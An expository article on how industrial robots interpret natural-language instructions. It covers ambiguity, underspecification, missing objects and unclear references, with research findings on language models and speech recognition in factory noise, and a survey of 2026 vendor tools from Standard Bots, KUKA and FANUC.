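# Ambiguity and Abstraction in Natural-Language Instructions to Industrial Robots

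## What a machine needs before it can act on an instruction

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that moves tools or parts around a workplace. Factories have used industrial robots since the 1960s, and for most of that time specialists have programmed them by writing code in a robot language or by leading the arm through positions for it to repeat. Natural-language instruction is an attempt to do some of this in ordinary speech or writing, mainly so that a worker with no training in programming could change what the machine does.

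People leave out most of the details when they describe work. Suppose an operator tells a robot, "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in." A human colleague would look at the plate, see which screws are on the tray and choose a suitable drill bit. A robot arm has no such habits, yet each of its motors needs a definite command, so another part of the system must supply the missing details. If it can't, the system may stop, ask the operator or guess, and the danger of an incomplete instruction depends heavily on which of these it does.

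### What the sentence supplies and what it leaves open

Liu and Zhang (2016), in *Generating machine-executable plans from end-user's natural-language instructions*, drew up a compact list of requirements while working with a Baxter industrial robot. Their method splits an instruction into sub-goals, such as "drill" and "clean", and demands five things for each: the preconditions for the operation, the location of the working spot, the sequence of actions, the tool, and any requirements the human has set. These are hard constraints. A sub-goal scores 1 if it meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, so the score behaves like a product:

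E = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Here each m is 1 if the plan meets that requirement and 0 if it does not. A plan that meets four of the five requirements therefore scores no higher than one that meets none. Liu and Zhang give "clean the surface" as an instruction that fails this test. Any person could act on it, but it does not specify the tool (a brush, say) or the motion (move down, sweep, move up) that the machine needs.

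Real motion needs finer detail than five headings. For the drilling instruction, the account looks roughly like this:

| What the machine needs | What the sentence gives | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| An object and its position | "the plate" | Which plate, if several lie within reach; how it lies and what holds it |
| A coordinate frame | Nothing | Whether positions count from the robot's base, the table or a corner of the plate |
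| A target point | "the center" | The center of which face, and its coordinates |
| A tool for each step | Hints in "drill" and "screw" | Bit diameter, brush or air jet, driver, size of screw |
| A path | Nothing | Direction of approach, clearance around clamps, retreat |
| Speeds | Nothing | Rotation of the drill, rate of advance, travel of the arm |
| Forces | Nothing | Thrust on the drill, pressure on the brush, torque on the screw |
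| An order of steps | Drill, clean, insert | Tool changes and inspections in between |
| A condition for stopping | Nothing | Depth of the hole, degree of cleanness, final tightness |

The order of steps is the only thing an instruction conveys more or less completely, and even that depends on convention. "And" does not strictly mean "and then", but Liu and Zhang's software, like most human listeners, assumes that steps should be done in the order they are mentioned.

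The coordinate frame is the easiest requirement to overlook, because people use their own without thinking about it. A frame is an origin and a set of axes from which the machine measures position. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (Parikka and Pieters, 2025), the software for a voice-controlled arm carried out the command to move "twenty centimeters to the left" by subtracting 0.2 meters from the arm's y coordinate. A person on the opposite side of the table would see the arm move to the right.

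A parameter is a value that an action needs before it can run, such as a position, a speed, a force or a choice of tool. Grounding means linking a word or phrase to a particular object, place or action in the machine's surroundings, such as linking "the plate" to one piece of metal in front of the camera. In Parikka and Pieters' system, the software passes a name such as "big bolt" to an object detector, which returns a position and whether it found a matching object. The program can then report a missing bolt aloud instead of reaching for one.

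Much of the information an instruction omits is available elsewhere in the factory. A drawing gives the depth of a hole, a process sheet gives the torque, and a camera can locate a plate. *Embodied intelligent industrial robotics* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of robots that perceive and plan for themselves, argues that an industrial robot needs three kinds of knowledge: general knowledge to interpret language, a map of its working environment that marks equipment and the limits of safe operation, and a structured record of the products it handles, their processes and their parameters. The review proposes extracting much of the product record automatically from process documents and design files.

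The same instruction can be nearly complete in one workplace and too incomplete to act on in another. In a robot cell that handles a single type of plate, with one drill bit and one size of screw, most of the details the robot needs are fixed before anybody speaks. A workshop that makes something different every week has to specify them again each time, yet a conversational robot would save the most programming in such workshops.

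### Four kinds of gap

The blanks in the instruction differ in kind, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

"Clean it" is ambiguous because "it" could refer to the hole or the whole plate. The speaker means one of these, but a listener cannot tell which from the words alone.

"Put a screw in" leaves out what the screw goes into. Linguists call this ellipsis, and it works between people because the listener can usually restore the missing words (here, presumably, "the hole").

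"Drill a hole" is clear enough as English, but it omits values such as the diameter and depth. This is underspecification, and analyzing the grammar more closely cannot supply the missing values because they are not in the sentence.

"Clean" is also abstract, because it names a result but leaves out the actions that would achieve it. Even if a machine has identified the right hole and has all its dimensions, the word does not specify whether to blow, brush or wipe.

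### From words to motion

There are three main ways to turn an instruction into machine motion. They differ in where they fill in details missing from the instruction and in whether anyone can see the result before the machine moves.

The simplest approach is a fixed list of voice commands, each of which a programmer has linked to a function. In a 2016 survey of industrial uses, Liu and Zhang described systems that let an operator choose a working state by saying "on" or "off", "quickly" or "slowly". They also described somewhat richer systems that accepted a template, such as "go to" plus a location, then "drop" plus an object. A system of this type can act on the drilling instruction only if its programmer included a command for drilling. Otherwise it does nothing, which is frustrating but fairly safe.

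A second approach uses a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to generate text, including computer code. Parikka and Pieters built such a system at Tampere University around a Franka Emika Panda arm. The operator presses a key and speaks. A speech recognizer converts the speech to text, and the software searches the text for fixed keywords such as "stop", which take effect immediately. If it finds none, it sends the text to the language model with a set of worked examples. The model writes a short Python program, and a controller executes it.

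This is far more flexible than a list. In one case the speaker hesitated, the recognizer wrote down "twotwenty centimeters", and the model still produced the intended 20. The model also fills gaps with defaults, which are values the system supplies when the instruction gives none. When told to "move a little down", it wrote a program that lowered the arm by 5 centimeters. Parikka and Pieters consider this a reasonable assumption and note that the examples in the prompt can steer such choices. But the operator never said 5 centimeters, and the generated program did not announce the figure before the arm moved. That hardly matters in open air, but a drill bit 3 centimeters above a plate would hit the plate.

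The model can call skills instead of composing every motion from scratch. A skill is a reusable robot action with named parameters and stated conditions for use. A drilling skill might require a position, a diameter, a depth and a rate of advance, and might not start until a sensor confirms that a clamp is holding the plate. If an instruction omits the depth, software can detect that the parameter is empty.

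Parikka and Pieters built a store of reusable functions that they call the Policy Bank. They added it because a language model often lacks the knowledge to act on requests such as "Weld the bottom seam". One function moves the arm to a preset handover position, announces that the hand will open in two seconds, waits and then opens it. A programmer can write such functions, or an operator can record one by saying "record policy", talking the robot through the task and saying "save policy". Zhang and colleagues describe the same division of labor on a larger scale, in which a planner breaks a request like "Please assemble 1,000 pressure-reducing valves" into subtasks and a lower-level controller turns each subtask into physical operations.

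The third route is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Google's RT series and OpenVLA are well-known examples. Zhang and colleagues explain that the network converts images, words and records of past movement into numbers in a common space and relates them to one another. A final stage, the action decoder, then produces control signals such as joint angles. The resulting movements determine how deep the hole is, and no text has to specify the depth.

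This last route, direct execution, turns an instruction into machine motion with no explicit, checkable statement of its meaning in between. Fixed commands are not direct execution, because a programmer has written down beforehand what each word will do. Generated code is not direct execution either, since a person or another program can read it before anything moves. But in Parikka and Pieters' design the controller takes over as soon as the code is ready, and the chance to check the code gives little protection to an operator who cannot read Python or has no time to.

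Zhang and colleagues also report that robots trained mainly for household settings lack support for industrial skills such as press-fitting and screwing. These robots could not carry out the end of the drilling instruction, "put a screw in", even if it were completely clear.

### Language instruction in factories in 2026

Companies now sell language tools for factory robots, mostly as programming aids. An operator or engineer describes a task, software drafts a program, and the robot runs it later. Robots that immediately act on spoken orders appear mainly in demonstrations.

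The clearest example on sale is from Standard Bots, an American manufacturer whose arms start at $29,500. Standard Bots says its built-in AI agent can "write, edit, and debug routines" from plain language. Machine Design's *Standard Bots Pitches Automation Playbook at Automate 2026* reports that the company showed the agent at a Chicago trade fair in June, along with a tool that finds objects from a typed description. In October, *You Can Now Vibe Code A Robot* (Koetsier, 2026) presented the chat interface as part of the company's new platform, in an enthusiastic article that includes no independent test. The company says hundreds of American manufacturers use its robots, but that figure does not measure how many program them by conversation. The software also lets users move the arm to an exact position and save it, so they do not have to give coordinates in words.

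Other products keep language further from the motors. ABB's *Robot programming made faster, easier, and more accessible* describes an assistant that uses the company's document library to answer programmers' questions and give step-by-step help. KUKA, a German robot maker, has gone further with an assistant that writes robot code. MTDCNC's *KUKA Launches AI-Assisted Simulation Field Test* (2026) reported in March that it was still in a field test with selected users. According to KUKA's *iiQWorks.Copilot*, the assistant works inside simulation software on an ordinary computer, not on the robot's controller, so that users can check and adjust its output first. KUKA's *Artificial intelligence in industrial automation and manufacturing* explains that trying AI-generated code directly on physical controllers "still poses risks". This admission is more persuasive than most of what vendors write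 about these tools because KUKA has little to gain from it.

The research group behind the review by Zhang and colleagues also reports some industrial use. In a Chinese newspaper report, *让工业机器人“动脑”办事？*, 伍, 张 and 吴 (2026) state that factories have adopted some modules of the group's framework, with good economic results. They do not name the modules. One of the three writers is the review's first author.

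FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, has made the boldest claims for direct conversation with robots. Its *Generative AI × Robots* describes a system that takes a spoken command, generates a Python program and runs it while monitoring its surroundings. In one sample task, the robot rolls a die and places it at the position matching the number shown. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) says the company "is applying" NVIDIA's AI to voice commands but gives no release date for that feature. Seisanzai Japan reported that, at an exhibition in May, FANUC used Google's Gemini model to read a handwritten parts order while a robot prepared the parts.

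These are demonstrations. Engineering Update's *FANUC accelerates Physical AI with Google collaboration* reports more than 1,000 robots shipped, but for "Physical AI-related applications", which could include robots that don't take natural-language instructions. FANUC also says that its Gemini-based agent "accurately interprets the intent behind ambiguous human instructions". Rolling dice and fetching parts on request are weak support for that claim, because neither task shows what the agent does when an instruction has two plausible readings and the wrong one would ruin the part.

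## Words and sentences with more than one meaning

An instruction can have two readings because one of its words has two meanings or because its words fit together in two ways. Linguists call both cases ambiguity.

Many workshop words are polysemous, which means they have several related senses. "Drill", "screw", "clamp" and "brush" each name an object and the action of using it. Homonyms are words that look and sound the same by accident and have unrelated meanings. One verb "tap" means to cut a screw thread inside a hole and another means to strike something lightly, so a robot told to "tap the housing" might fetch a thread cutter or a mallet.

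A phrase is structurally ambiguous when the grammar allows its words to be grouped in more than one way, while each word keeps its usual meaning. A "small parts bin" may be a bin for small parts or a small bin for parts.

Underspecification, as in "drill a hole" with no depth given, differs from ambiguity because the sentence has only one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be raw or cooked. Raw steak would be a mistake in a restaurant but not at a butcher's, although the words mean the same in both places.

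Robotics researchers often use "ambiguous" more broadly. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) applies it to any instruction so vague or incomplete that a machine must either ask for clarification or resort to "hazardous guesswork". This definition is useful for safety, but it covers problems that need different solutions. Context can show which meaning of "tap" the speaker intended, but if an instruction omits a depth, the robot has to get it from a drawing, a stored setting or a person.

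### A test for ambiguity

One standard test uses a sentence that leaves words out. The missing words must have the same meaning as the words they repeat, so an ambiguous phrase cannot switch meanings halfway. Take "The apprentice saw her drill, and so did the foreman." Perhaps both of them saw a tool, or perhaps both watched a woman drilling. The sentence cannot mean that the apprentice saw the tool and the foreman watched the work, which is evidence that "her drill" has two separate meanings. (Strictly, the test applies to the whole phrase, because "her" changes its role along with "drill".)

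"Clean" gives a different result. "The day shift cleaned the plate, and so did the night shift" is true even if one shift used a brush and the other a cloth. So a single meaning of "clean" covers both brushing and wiping, and a better dictionary would not help a robot choose between them.

Philosophers disagree about whether such tests work for polysemy. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds normal, although the thing on the shelf is a copy and the bestseller is a text. Several philosophers conclude that a polysemous word can have two meanings at once, so a normal-sounding sentence is weak evidence that the word has only one meaning. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, reply that the example counts against the tests only if "on the shelf" and "a bestseller" require different meanings of "book". In their view, a text can be on a shelf,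 so "book" can mean the text throughout. They accept that this may make the tests much harder to use.

The same issue arises with a workshop instruction such as "Take the drawing off the bench and follow it." The robot needs to find both the sheet of paper for its gripper to pick up and the dimensions on it for its planning software to use, whichever side is right about how many meanings "drawing" has.

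### Why keywords are not enough

Liu and Zhang give three pairs of sentences that share a keyword but call for different responses from their robot:

| Keyword | An order for the robot | Not an order for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| remove | "Remove the dust in middle with a brush." | "Wait, I need to remove the tools on the surface." |
| drill | "At the bottom-right corner drill a hole." | "Eh, the drill is missing." |
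| install | "Then install a screw at the created hole." | "First I will install a drill on your arm." |

Grammar is enough to distinguish the two meanings of "drill". The word is a verb in the order "drill a hole", where it takes an object, and a noun in "the drill is missing", where it follows "the". A program that labels words as nouns and verbs could tell these sentences apart without knowing anything about drilling.

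The same program would fail on "remove" because it is a verb with an object in both sentences. The neighboring words distinguish the two meanings, since cleaning removes dust but not tools, and "I need to" shows that the speaker will do the removing. "Install" can likewise refer to one of the robot's tasks, such as putting in a screw, or to something the speaker is about to do, such as fitting a drill to the robot's arm.

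Only "drill" is clearly ambiguous in these examples. "The robot removed the dust, and the operator the tools" is a normal sentence, which suggests that "remove" has the same meaning in both clauses. The software still has to work out whether the sentence is an order and, if so, for which task.

A keyword-spotting program starts a task whenever it finds the task's name, without working out what the sentence means. It would respond to "the drill is missing" by trying to drill. "Install a drill on your arm" contains the names of two tasks, and if the program chose drilling, the motor could start while the speaker's hands were on the tool. Even a trained classifier made mistakes when Liu and Zhang tested it with only keyword features. About one in ten of the sentences it labeled as cleaning should have had a different label.

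Keywords suit some commands better than others. Parikka and Pieters' software reacts to "stop" wherever the word appears, so "push it against the stop" would probably cause an unnecessary halt. The robot arm in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) also has a spoken emergency stop, which lasts until the user says "okay". That is a poor choice of word because people often say "okay" to colleagues and could release the robot by accident. "Execute" is a better choice for ordinary commands, which the software passes on only when they end with that word.

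### One meaning in several wordings

Liu and Zhang illustrate how variable language is with "drill a hole", "bore one hole", "drilling one bore" and "create an unthreaded hole". These are paraphrases of a single meaning, which is the opposite problem from the ambiguity caused by polysemy, where one word has several meanings.

A machine with a fixed list of commands usually does nothing when given an unfamiliar paraphrase of one, and the operator tries again. But if the software picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, the machine moves, and the operator may learn of the mistake only by watching the machine.

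A longer list of synonyms can help a robot recognize paraphrases, but it can also add ambiguity. Liu and Zhang's keywords for cleaning include "sweep" and "remove", so a robot using them could mistake a remark about removing tools for an order to clean. Some synonyms are also inexact. Machinists often use "bore" to mean enlarging an existing hole to an accurate diameter, so a robot that treats "bore" as another word for "drill" could choose the wrong tool.

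### Phrases that attach in two places

A phrase starting with "with" can describe an object or name a tool, even in sentences that look alike. In "clean the plate with the brush", the phrase attaches to "clean" and names the tool. Holes cannot clean anything, so in "clean the plate with the holes" the phrase must attach to "the plate" and identify which plate the speaker means.

In the instruction "Clean the plate with the brush", the brush is probably the tool. But if there are two plates on the table and the brush is resting on one of them, the speaker may be using the brush to point out that plate. The first reading doesn't specify which plate to clean, while the second identifies the plate but leaves the robot without a tool.

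Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *Trick or Neat*, make the same point with a man who "saw the woman with the telescope" and one who "saw the woman with the dress". Both sentences have two possible structures, but the second has only one plausible reading because people don't use a dress to see. They also cite reading-time experiments in which people preferred to attach phrases like "with the telescope" to the verb when they had no other clues.

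Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, found a strong preference of this kind in Gemma-2, a small language model. They wrote 100 prompts that made a tool and a feature of the object equally plausible. One prompt mentioned that a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, then ended with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a" for the model to complete. The model named the tool in 75% of cases, the feature in 4% and something else in the rest. The test measured how the model completes sentences, not how it interprets them, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a robot whose software had the same bias would tend to read "with the brush" as naming the tool even when the speaker used it to identify a plate.

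Words such as "a" and "every" cause another structural problem. "Drill a hole in the plates" can mean:

- For every plate p, there is a hole h in p: ∀p ∃h In(h, p)
- There is one hole h that is in every plate p: ∃h ∀p In(h, p)

The instruction "Drill a hole through every plate" has what linguists call scope ambiguity. One reading allows a separate hole in each plate, and the other requires a single hole through all of them. If the plates lie side by side, the robot can use a camera to rule out the single hole. If they are stacked, either reading is possible.

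Inspection may not reveal the mistake. A hole through the whole stack puts a hole in every plate, so the second formula implies the first, but not the reverse. Suppose the operator wanted one hole for a long bolt, but the robot drilled the plates separately. A check that every plate has a hole would pass even if the holes did not line up and the bolt did not fit.

Ambiguous scope can also weaken a safety rule. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) discusses the requirement "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." The natural reading covers all hazardous areas, but the sentence can also mean that there is some particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid, in which case the requirement does not cover the others.

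### Spoken instructions

Speech adds confusions that do not exist in writing. "Drill four holes" sounds like "drill for holes", and "fifteen millimeters" sounds close to "fifty millimeters". Speech can also remove an ambiguity, since a pause or a stressed word may show how the speaker groups the words in a sentence. Software that converts speech to plain text usually loses these clues.

Factory noise makes speech recognition harder. Turcotte and Grondin (2026), in *Lend me an Ear*, mixed recorded speech with noise from sources including a drill, compressed air, an engine and a vacuum pump. They ran the mixed recordings through the base version of Whisper, a widely used speech recognizer, and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, the speech and the noise are equally strong, and at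 −5 decibels the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

| Speech relative to noise | Directional microphone | Fixed square array | Microphones moved toward the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 40.4% | 36.1% | 17.4% |
| 0 dB | 25.2% | 19.2% | 10.5% |
| 5 dB | 16.2% | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| 10 dB | 11.4% | 10.5% | 7.4% |

For the results in the last column, a robot arm moved some of the microphones closer to the speaker, which roughly halved the errors in the loudest conditions. Both arrays also used noise-reduction software. The speaker was a loudspeaker with a printed face, and Whisper has larger versions, so these figures are a better guide to the effect of noise than to the best available performance.

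*The Talking Robot* (2026) reports an even sharper decline in Whisper's accuracy with computer-generated speech. Whisper got 0.1% of characters wrong without noise, 7.6% at 5 decibels and 35.8% at 0 decibels.

Other results are more encouraging. *EBuddy* (2026) cites work on collaborative robots as evidence that speech recognition can be reliable in noise, even with technical vocabulary. In *Architecting Large Action Models*, three people each spoke 30 commands to a robot arm, and the system recognized and passed on 97.9% of them correctly. The occasional errors came only in longer instructions with several steps. The trial was small, but this pattern is a concern because a request to drill, clean and insert a screw also has several steps.

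At a word error rate of 10%, the 16-word instruction "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in" would contain between one and two errors on average. Many would be harmless, such as "the" in place of "a". But word error rate gives the same weight to "fifty" in place of "fifteen", which produces a sensible command with the wrong depth.

### How well language models choose a meaning

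Current language models can usually choose the right meaning of an everyday English word, at least when given a list of possible meanings. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), the best model picked the right dictionary meaning for 95.6% of 4,861 words in context. The top score rose to 98.7% when the researchers merged closely related meanings. Specialized systems had stayed at around 79% to 83% for years, partly because the answer key contained mistakes. Human experts also struggle with the finest distinctions. Three lexicographers reviewed 363 disputed cases and all agreed on a meaning in only 124.

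Listing a word's possible meanings helps language models tell them apart. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked six open models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. With prompts that asked for an explanation, average accuracy on broad distinctions rose from 78.5% to 84.9% when the models were given the list. Without it, they often drew distinctions that were too fine, such as treating a social club and a club's governing body as different meanings of "club".

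This helps with industrial robots, because their list of meanings can be short. A robot that can only drill, clean and install screws does not need every dictionary meaning of "drill". But its list needs a "none of these" entry, or the software will have to assign a remark such as "the drill is missing" to one of the tasks. Liu and Zhang included such a category. Philippov and colleagues' test required models to choose one of the listed meanings every time, so the scores do not measure how well the models would reject a remark that is not an order.

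Systems may also misread trade vocabulary. To "face" a part is to machine its end flat, and to "dress" a grinding wheel is to restore its cutting surface. *Inspicio* (2026), summarizing earlier studies, notes that even the strongest systems make mistakes with rare or subtle meanings, so high scores on general English are weak evidence that a system will understand such terms.

Small models running on factory computers can fail on much more ordinary words. Parikka and Pieters' system completed 39 of 50 test commands, and two of the failures involved the phrase "back the other way". The model apparently confused "back" meaning "return" with "back" meaning "backwards", and the code it generated would have moved the arm in the wrong direction.

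Language models still handle ambiguous sentence structure less well than ambiguous words. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tested people and language models on Turkish sentences in which a description could apply to either of two nouns. When one reading described a more likely event, people shifted strongly toward it, but the models shifted weakly or inconsistently, and sometimes in the wrong direction. A robot needs to know what is likely in order to work out that holes are a feature of a plate and a brush is the tool for cleaning it.

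A robot also has to notice that an instruction has a second meaning before it can ask about it, and a model can be good at picking the most likely meaning without being good at noticing others. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four open models, each with roughly 7 billion parameters, whether sentences were ambiguous. On the structural examples, their average accuracy ranged from 36% to 53%, no better than guessing. However, simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of two of the models identified ambiguous variants of the telescope sentence with about 90% accuracy, so those models had information about the ambiguity that their answers did not reflect. All four models are small and old by 2026 standards. Larger models may well do better, but high scores for choosing a word's meaning do not show that they would.

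## Words left out and unclear references

A machinist can tell a colleague to "drill, then wipe" without naming the part, the spot or the cloth, because both can see the job, remember the last part they made and know what this one is for. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) uses the term for everything a group of people believe they share. Some of it comes from belonging to a community, so any two machinists know what a burr is even if they have never met. The rest comes from shared experience, so only the morning shift may know which plate is "the bad one".

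Speakers leave out what they expect the listener to work out from common ground. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that every efficient communication system will be ambiguous as long as context carries information about meaning. An operator who doesn't name the plate is therefore using language normally, and a rule that operators must spell everything out would work against a strong habit.

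Each side also has to know what the other knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of a woman who emails the same news to two men separately. Both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. An operator and a robot are often in a similar position. The robot's camera may have located the plate, but unless a screen shows this, the operator has to guess how much to say.

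### Evidence from recipes

Linguists have studied this kind of omission mostly in recipes, which, like workshop instructions, give step-by-step orders for working on something. In *Recipes in Malagasy and Other Languages*, Paul and Massam note that "Add carrots and season. Boil for about 3 minutes" is normal in a cookbook, but "I'll boil for about 3 minutes" sounds wrong in a story about making dinner. They argue that recipes allow the omission because the reader is obviously the person who will do the work, and the food is so prominent that the writer need not keep naming it.

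*Constituting Context* (Bender, 1999) reports the linguist Christopher Culy's counts from 50 recipes in five cookbooks. Depending on the book, the writers left out 29.1% to 45.4% of the objects of their verbs. When they did not repeat the noun, they left the object out instead of using a pronoun at least 80.4% of the time.

Paul and Massam (2020), in *A Recipe for Nullness*, say that instruction manuals share this preference, but Culy's figures cover only recipes. Spoken orders may also leave out fewer objects than written ones. *Variation (Special Contexts, Registers and Dialects)*, a thesis chapter, calls "Ok Sue, now shape into little balls" odd and suggests, without data, that people name the object when the listener is present and about to act. Bender did hear three omitted objects in 13 minutes of a cooking program, although its chefs were addressing an audience. If the suggestion is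 right, a robot that reads process sheets will encounter more omissions than one that takes spoken orders.

### What the listener has to fill in

In "drill, then wipe", the verb "wipe" has no object, and the missing object's referent (the thing it refers to) could be the hole, the plate or the drill bit. *Unrealized Arguments and the Grammar of Context* (Chaves, Kay and Michaelis, 2025) distinguishes two ways of understanding a missing object. It can be a particular thing the listener can identify, or merely "something", as in "the apprentice is painting". Instructions normally call for a particular thing, so a program that interpreted the missing object as "something" could wipe the bench instead and still record the task as complete.

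Sometimes an instruction names something that no earlier step mentioned. After drilling, an operator may say "blow out the chips" without having mentioned any chips, because the drilling made them. Recipes have the same problem when they say "cover with sauce" and no earlier step uses the word "sauce". *Semi-automatic annotation process for procedural texts* describes a 2012 project that addressed this by analyzing thousands of recipes to find which ingredients usually make up a sauce. A workshop system would need a list of what each operation leaves behind, such as chips and burrs from drilling.

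A pronoun gives the listener slightly more information than leaving the noun out. "It" refers to one thing and "them" to several, so if the robot had drilled four holes in a plate, "clean them" would rule out the plate.

A definite description, such as "the center point", implies that only one thing fits it. But the center could be that of the plate, a raised area on the plate or the work table. Even when the part is known, "center" may have more than one meaning. Suppose someone makes an L-shaped bracket by cutting a 60-millimeter square from one corner of a 100-millimeter square. A vision program that draws a box around the bracket and takes the middle of the box gets the point (50, 50), measured in millimeters from the outer corner of the L. That point is in the empty space where the square was cut out. The center of area, at about (39, 39), is in the metal but less than 2 millimeters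 from the inner corner, so most drill bits would break through the edge.

Words such as "that", "here" and "over there" usually depend on a gesture. In Clark's example, a man says a museum is "over there" and has to point before his companion can tell which building he means. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) uses "Move that over there", with no gesture or earlier conversation, as an example of an instruction that a robot should not carry out. Even a gesture may be too coarse. At a distance of one meter, an error of five degrees in reading a finger's direction shifts the target by almost 9 centimeters, which is too much for choosing between holes 2 centimeters apart.

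Other expressions depend on where the speaker is standing. Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, give the example "I want the book on the right side". For a plate lying flat, "upper right" usually means the far corner on the speaker's right. If the operator and the robot face each other across the table, both directions reverse. On a plate of width W and depth H, a point that the operator would place at (x, y) has these coordinates from the robot's side:

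(x, y) → (W − x, H − y)

Suppose a plate measures 200 by 100 millimeters and the operator wants a hole near the upper right corner, at (190, 90). A robot facing the operator that interprets "upper right" from its own side will drill at the operator's (10, 10), in the opposite corner. A drawing adds another viewpoint, and if the plate lies face down, left and right may be reversed relative to the drawing while near and far stay the same. The center of a rectangular plate is in the same place from every side, so "drill a hole at the center of the plate" at least avoids this problem.

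### How software finds a referent

A common method has three steps. The software collects candidates, removes those that grammar or physics rules out, and ranks the rest.

A pronoun in an instruction may refer to something mentioned in the conversation or present in the scene. In *Converting Natural Language Route Instructions into Robot Executable Procedures*, Lauria, Kyriacou and colleagues kept a formal record of the things mentioned in a dialogue and let a pronoun refer only to those that the sentence structure made available. For example, in "Don't drill a hole in the plate, just clean it", "it" cannot mean the hole because there will not be one. Physical knowledge also rules out some objects, such as a plate too heavy for the gripper when the order is "pick it up".

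The usual ranking rule is recency, which favors whatever was mentioned last. *Automatic case acquisition from texts for process-oriented case-based reasoning* (2013) adapts this rule to instructions by assuming that a missing object refers to whatever the previous action produced. The system treats pronouns as missing objects too. According to the paper, this simple approach is usually enough for instruction texts.

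It doesn't always work for the drilling instruction, "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in." The operator has named a hole, a center and a plate. Grammar allows all of them, since each is a single thing. Physics removes the center, because nobody can clean a point. The hole and the plate remain, and the ranking rules disagree about them:

| Ranking question | Answer |
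|---|---|
| Which did the operator name last? | The plate |
| Which did the previous action produce? | The hole |
| Which must be clean before the screw goes in? | The hole, and also the surface under the screw's head |

Most people would probably choose the hole, but the plate is also a reasonable reading, because drilling scatters chips over the plate and a chip under the head would stop the screw from sitting flat. The choice affects the result, since blowing air into the hole could leave chips on the surface, while wiping the surface could push them into the hole.

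"Put a screw in" also leaves two possible readings, "in the hole" and "in the plate". If the plate has only one hole, the choice makes no difference, because a screw in the hole is also in the plate. Software could avoid many unnecessary questions by checking whether the remaining readings lead to different motions.

Fixed ranking rules also fail in ordinary cases. In a dialogue that Lauria and colleagues recorded, someone giving directions to a post office mentions several streets and turnings before ending with "it's the next building on your right", where "it" still means the post office. Paul and Massam describe a Malagasy recipe sentence that translates as "Remove the stems of the leafy vegetables and put in pot." Malagasy grammar makes the stems the missing object, so a cook who followed the grammar would put the stems in the pot instead of throwing them away. A robot with a rigid rule,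 told to "take the cap off the valve and put in the fixture", could likewise clamp the cap instead of the valve.

A ranking also needs a standard for when the best candidate is good enough. Kirk, Nyga and Beetz, in *Controlled Natural Languages for Language Generation in Artificial Cognition*, identify three reasons why a program may fail to fill in missing information: no candidate is likely enough, the leading candidates are too close, or the best one is not available. Given "flip the pancake", which leaves out the tool, their program gave a spatula and tongs a probability of 0.5 each, so it asked which to use. Without a minimum difference between scores, a program could choose the tongs because they came first in its list.

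### False premises

A false premise is something that a speaker takes for granted in an instruction and that is not so. Anyone who says "Put a screw in the hole" takes it for granted that there is exactly one suitable hole. If S(h) means "h is a suitable hole", the assumption is:

∃h [S(h) ∧ ∀g (S(g) → g = h)]

"Put a screw in the hole" carries the assumption that there is exactly one suitable hole. The assumption is false if the plate has no hole or has three suitable ones. "Don't put a screw in the hole" carries the same assumption, which shows that the assumption is separate from the order itself.

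Consider a human helper and a literal machine, meaning one that matches the word "hole" against the output of its object detector and uses nothing else:

| Suitable holes | Human helper | Literal machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Turns the plate over, wonders whether somebody forgot to drill it, and tells the operator | Stops if the detector reports that it found nothing, but may drive the screw into a dark spot that the detector mistakes for a hole |
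| Three | Looks for the freshly drilled hole or one that matches the screws already fitted, and asks if that doesn't help | May take the first hole in the detector's list |

Software can often catch a missing hole more easily than it can catch several possible holes, as with the missing bolt in Parikka and Pieters' system. A program that checks only whether its detector found something counts three holes as a success.

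Yeke and colleagues use these terms more narrowly. They call an absent object a "missing referent" and reserve "false premise" for an order whose result already holds, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. Such an order is often harmless, but if a programmer has made "close the clamp" switch the clamp between open and closed, giving the order when the clamp is already closed will release the part.

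### What cameras and dialogue history can settle

One objection is that missing words and unclear references are a problem only for machines that receive no information besides words. A robot with a camera and a record of the conversation has much of the information that a human helper would use.

In many everyday cases, a robot can resolve an unclear reference using its camera or its log. If there is one plate on the table, the robot can use its camera to identify "the plate". If it has just drilled a hole, its log records the location more precisely than a person would remember it. Clark argues that chatbots can establish only limited common ground with people because they have no life history. This limits an industrial robot less, since a record of the morning's work covers much of the relevant history.

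A robot can also move its camera to get missing information, but this doesn't always tell it what the speaker means. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must fetch a toy car from under a table and can't see whether the car is there, but can go and look. The paper contrasts this with an order to pick up "the apple" from a table with several apples, where the robot can already see everything and still doesn't know which one the speaker wants. Three identical holes present the same difficulty. Viewpoint lies in between, because a camera can show where the operator is standing but not whether "right" means the operator's right or the robot's.

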